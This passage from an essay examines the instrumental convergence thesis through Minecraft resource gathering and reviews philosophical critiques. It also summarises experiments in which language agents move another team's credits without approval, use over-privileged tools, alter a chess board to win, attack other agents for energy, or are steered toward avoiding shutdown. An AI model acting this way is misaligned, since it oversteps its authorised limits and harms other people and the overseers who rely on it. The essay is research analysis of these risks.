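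Minecraft experiments can't show whether the real environment has the right structure. Wood became convergent only through about six weeks of changes to the game in early 2010. Since a few weeks of development can change which resources are convergent within one game, we can't assume that the final version matches the world. For each real resource, we have to check how many goals it helps with, what could replace it and how hard it is to get. Money and electricity help with many goals and are hard to replace, but wood outside Minecraft usually has substitutes.

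### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The time and effort it takes to get a resource are central to the main philosophical criticism of the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help with many aims, but earning it can take time that a person values more than the money. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, a log might make a long search for a cave slightly safer, but it isn't obvious whether that is enough to count as promoting the goal of finding one.

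One of Gallow's examples closely matches a Minecraft task. In the example, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would delay the delivery. In Fan and colleagues' cow-milking task, the player starts with an empty bucket, and stopping to chop a tree would also cause a delay. A player without a bucket would have to make one from iron, which normally starts with gathering wood. Gallow's agent can likewise skip the gathering because other people have already stocked the store with milk.

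Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow assigns each possible world, or way things might turn out, an independent random number for how much the agent desires it. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{\,n-1}$ chance of being chosen, so a player deciding whether to chop, dig or walk on has at least a 25 percent chance of doing each.

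Gallow does find three biases. The first is toward acts that leave less to chance, which the model measures by

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs act $A$. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for one with four equally likely results. An act with a high value is more likely to be the agent's favorite, and also more likely to be its least favorite. Chopping a nearby tree has a more predictable result than exploring a cave, but so does digging up dirt, so this bias doesn't favor useful materials in particular.

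The second bias, toward keeping one's present desires, has little to do with gathering. The third, toward choices that allow more choices later, applies to wood. Suppose a player has enough planks for any one of ten items and can either make a boat now or save the planks for one of the other nine. If each item is equally likely to be the player's favorite, the player will wait nine times in ten. Logs and planks are valuable in Minecraft largely because they keep such choices open.

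But an agent can keep its choices open without accumulating things or staying safe. Gallow shows this with repeated Russian roulette, which has an equivalent in hardcore mode. A player can retire to a safe house, which ends the game, or enter a mine where one visitor in six dies. Survivors get the same choice again. Most possible plans begin by entering the mine, because only that option leads to further decisions, so an agent with random desires would probably go in and risk everything it has.

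The even odds depend heavily on the assumption that desires for different worlds are independent. Two worlds in which the player has the same diamond, but got it by different routes, are assigned unrelated values, so a random draw would almost never produce an agent that just wants a diamond by whatever route is easiest. Yet people do give agents such goals, and tools help with these goals because many different paths count equally as success. Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument and suggests that training an agent for a task may well make it want to do that task. The even odds are a good reply to the claim that we can predict resource acquisition while knowing nothing about an agent's desires, but they are much less relevant to an agent that someone has asked for an iron pickaxe.

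### How general a resource has to be

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes random goals but defends a version of the thesis. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is that set in situation $t$, the agent has more power in $t_i$ than in $t_j$ when

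$$\mathcal{L}(t_j) \subset \mathcal{L}(t_i)$$

That is, it could do everything it could do before and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose $t_i$. A free iron pickaxe roughly meets this condition, since a player can always throw it away.

The prediction becomes much stronger when a resource expands the agent's possibilities in every direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then want the resource and take at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power as examples, though they fit only with "quite a bit of idealization". No ordinary Minecraft item comes close to meeting this condition. A pickaxe, for example, doesn't help a player who wants to find the ocean.

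Switching to creative mode would help with almost any goal in Minecraft. A survival player who switched could fly to the ocean, build a castle or take a stack of diamonds from the menu, and would give up only goals such as earning the diamonds fairly. This resembles what Tarsney calls near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. The instrumental convergence thesis is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. Where an agent has many rivals, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, we may learn "relatively little" from the thesis. Most Minecraft agents cannot gain anything like creative mode, so their behavior is poor evidence about agents that could.

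Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with random goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

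| Agent | Chance of a good outcome after ruling one out | After raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all outcomes but one | 100% | 92% |
| Wants only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

A choice between armor and a pickaxe is similar. The armor is better for a player who only wants to avoid dying, and the pickaxe is better for one who only wants to find a diamond. We can't tell which item gives more power without knowing something about the player's goal. This is also why replacing two goals in the earlier ten-goal example reversed the ranking of the log and the iron pickaxe.

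### From wanting wood to taking it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a tendency to pursue resources would be far from enough to support arguments for catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that certain things would help with many goals, the next is that many agents would pursue them, and the strongest is that many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot robs banks because chess is its only goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even without a risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

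In Minecraft, the weakest claim is that a log is useful, and the next is that an agent chops down a tree to get one. The equivalent of the strongest would be an agent that strips the whole server and leaves nobody else able to play. Two separate things have to change between the second claim and the third:

| | Nobody owns it | Someone else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the goal | Chop four logs in a forest | Take four logs out of a neighbor's wall |
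| As much as possible | Fell every tree in reach | Empty every chest on the server |

Nearly all the gathering that researchers have measured in Minecraft belongs in the left-hand column, and much of it in the top left. An agent can move to the right without moving down a row. The game makes this easy because a log in a wall is the same block as a log in a tree, and nothing in the block identifies an owner.

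Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't automatically reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group ordering pizza would accept anyone's suggestion, each person has complete control over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way. In Minecraft, four players who all want to kill the dragon can share every tool, but if two players each need the last tree, only one can have it. Tarsney doesn't settle when an agent seeking power for itself would also have reason to take it from others.

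Thorstad also criticizes the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which use the POWER measure and imply that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In their model, shutdown is a single dead-end state, so it leaves the agent few options. Thorstad imagines replacing this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it.

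Suppose a Minecraft world had a one-way door into a sealed maze with more rooms than the rest of the world has places. A player who wants diamonds would surely ignore the maze, but counting states predicts that agents would enter it. If they did, we would have an easy way to contain them. This is a serious problem for predictions based on random rewards over states. It doesn't affect predictions based on the goals people actually set, because adding empty rooms doesn't change how many of those goals need wood.

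Thorstad also argues that failures in simple agents may not carry over to language models. The agents that hoarded keys and cut down every tree were small networks, while any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused. The refusal is evidence about what the model understands, but an agent can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when a task gets difficult.

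### Gathering enough and gathering without limit

An agent that wants to be sure of success has a reason to collect spares, but this reason weakens quickly. Suppose a player needs one working pickaxe for a job, and each pickaxe independently has a 10 percent chance of being lost first. With $k$ pickaxes the chance of success is $1 - 0.1^k$:

| Pickaxes | Chance of success | Gain from the last one |
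|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 points |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

If the time it takes to make a pickaxe is worth one percentage point of success to the player, the best number to make is two. If that time is worth a hundredth of a point, the best number is only four. The player would keep making pickaxes forever only if the time were worth nothing.

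An agent has more reason to keep gathering when its goal has no end point. To a player who wants as many diamonds as possible, the thousandth is worth as much as the first, so another pickaxe is worth making whenever it would increase the total. VPT's unlimited diamond reward set a goal of this kind. Unlimited gathering therefore requires an open-ended goal or resources that take almost no effort to gather, and most Minecraft tasks have neither. A goal such as maximizing a company's profit is open-ended, and money is cheap to store, so that case would be much less reassuring.

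### Language models outside games

A language agent working in an office system has more realistic opportunities to take what belongs to others. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks of this kind in a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally prohibited. In one task, the agent had to deal with a budget shortfall before the shortfall slowed down a cloud service. The agent could cut usage, ask for an extension, or use a tool to move credits from another team's account without the required approval.

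The researchers ran every model three times on each task under eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The agents took a shortcut in 5.1 percent of them. The table shows the rates under six conditions, each with 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut prohibited, official route open | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
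| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut prohibited, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The fall from 8.1 to 0.5 percent is the closest equivalent outside games to making wood useless in Minecraft. The agents almost never took the shortcut when it didn't help, which suggests that they took it because it was useful. They also took it far more often when nothing else would complete the task. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

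The amounts taken were also limited. In one run with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. However, the budget task calls for a fixed amount, so an agent has little reason to take more. Each task also has only one goal, so the experiment can test whether a shortcut is instrumental but not whether it is convergent.

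The results weaken Thorstad's argument, which is based on what models understand. In 69 of the 83 cases that a later audit confirmed as shortcuts, the model had opened a document containing the relevant rule or limit before it acted. But simple measures reduced shortcuts in a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks. The models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles, and also to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report obstacles.

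Many other experiments on power-seeking have less to do with gathering resources. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers often look at whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one report, agents playing chess against the powerful program Stockfish sometimes altered the board. Omohundro's chess robot would acquire computing power or money, but these agents didn't, because altering the board was a more direct way to win.

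*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use more access than they need. Each of 544 scenarios offered three tools with limited access and three with broader access, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers then made the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of eleven models used a broader tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

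When the agents used tools with more access than they needed, it was like borrowing a diamond pickaxe to break ordinary stone after a stone pickaxe has slipped twice. This is excessive, but it doesn't clearly show a desire for access as such, since the agents mostly turned to broader tools when the limited ones seemed not to work. Some of them may not have noticed the difference in access. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that stating each tool's level of access reduced unnecessary use of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, though, the information mainly delayed the switch until the agents had tried all the limited tools.

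The wording of a prompt can have an even larger effect. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) that cover behavior such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication and gaining unauthorized access. Hoscilowicz added a short ending to each prompt that either encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed or told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. Another model classified 82 percent of responses from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as convergent behavior with the first ending and 3 percent with the second. Both endings steer the model, so the gap doesn't show how it would behave without either. The responses were also text, which is weaker evidence than a transfer of credits.

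In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no goal. The agents lived on a grid, used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could collect energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. Where energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

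The researchers also put two agents side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, two Gemini models in 50 percent, and five other models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. These are older models. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so each model may have had only six trials. The agents' instructions also listed attacking as an available action.

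When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 percent to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. When a language model plays Minecraft, the game setting is usually apparent, and for some models this alone may change how they treat other players' property.
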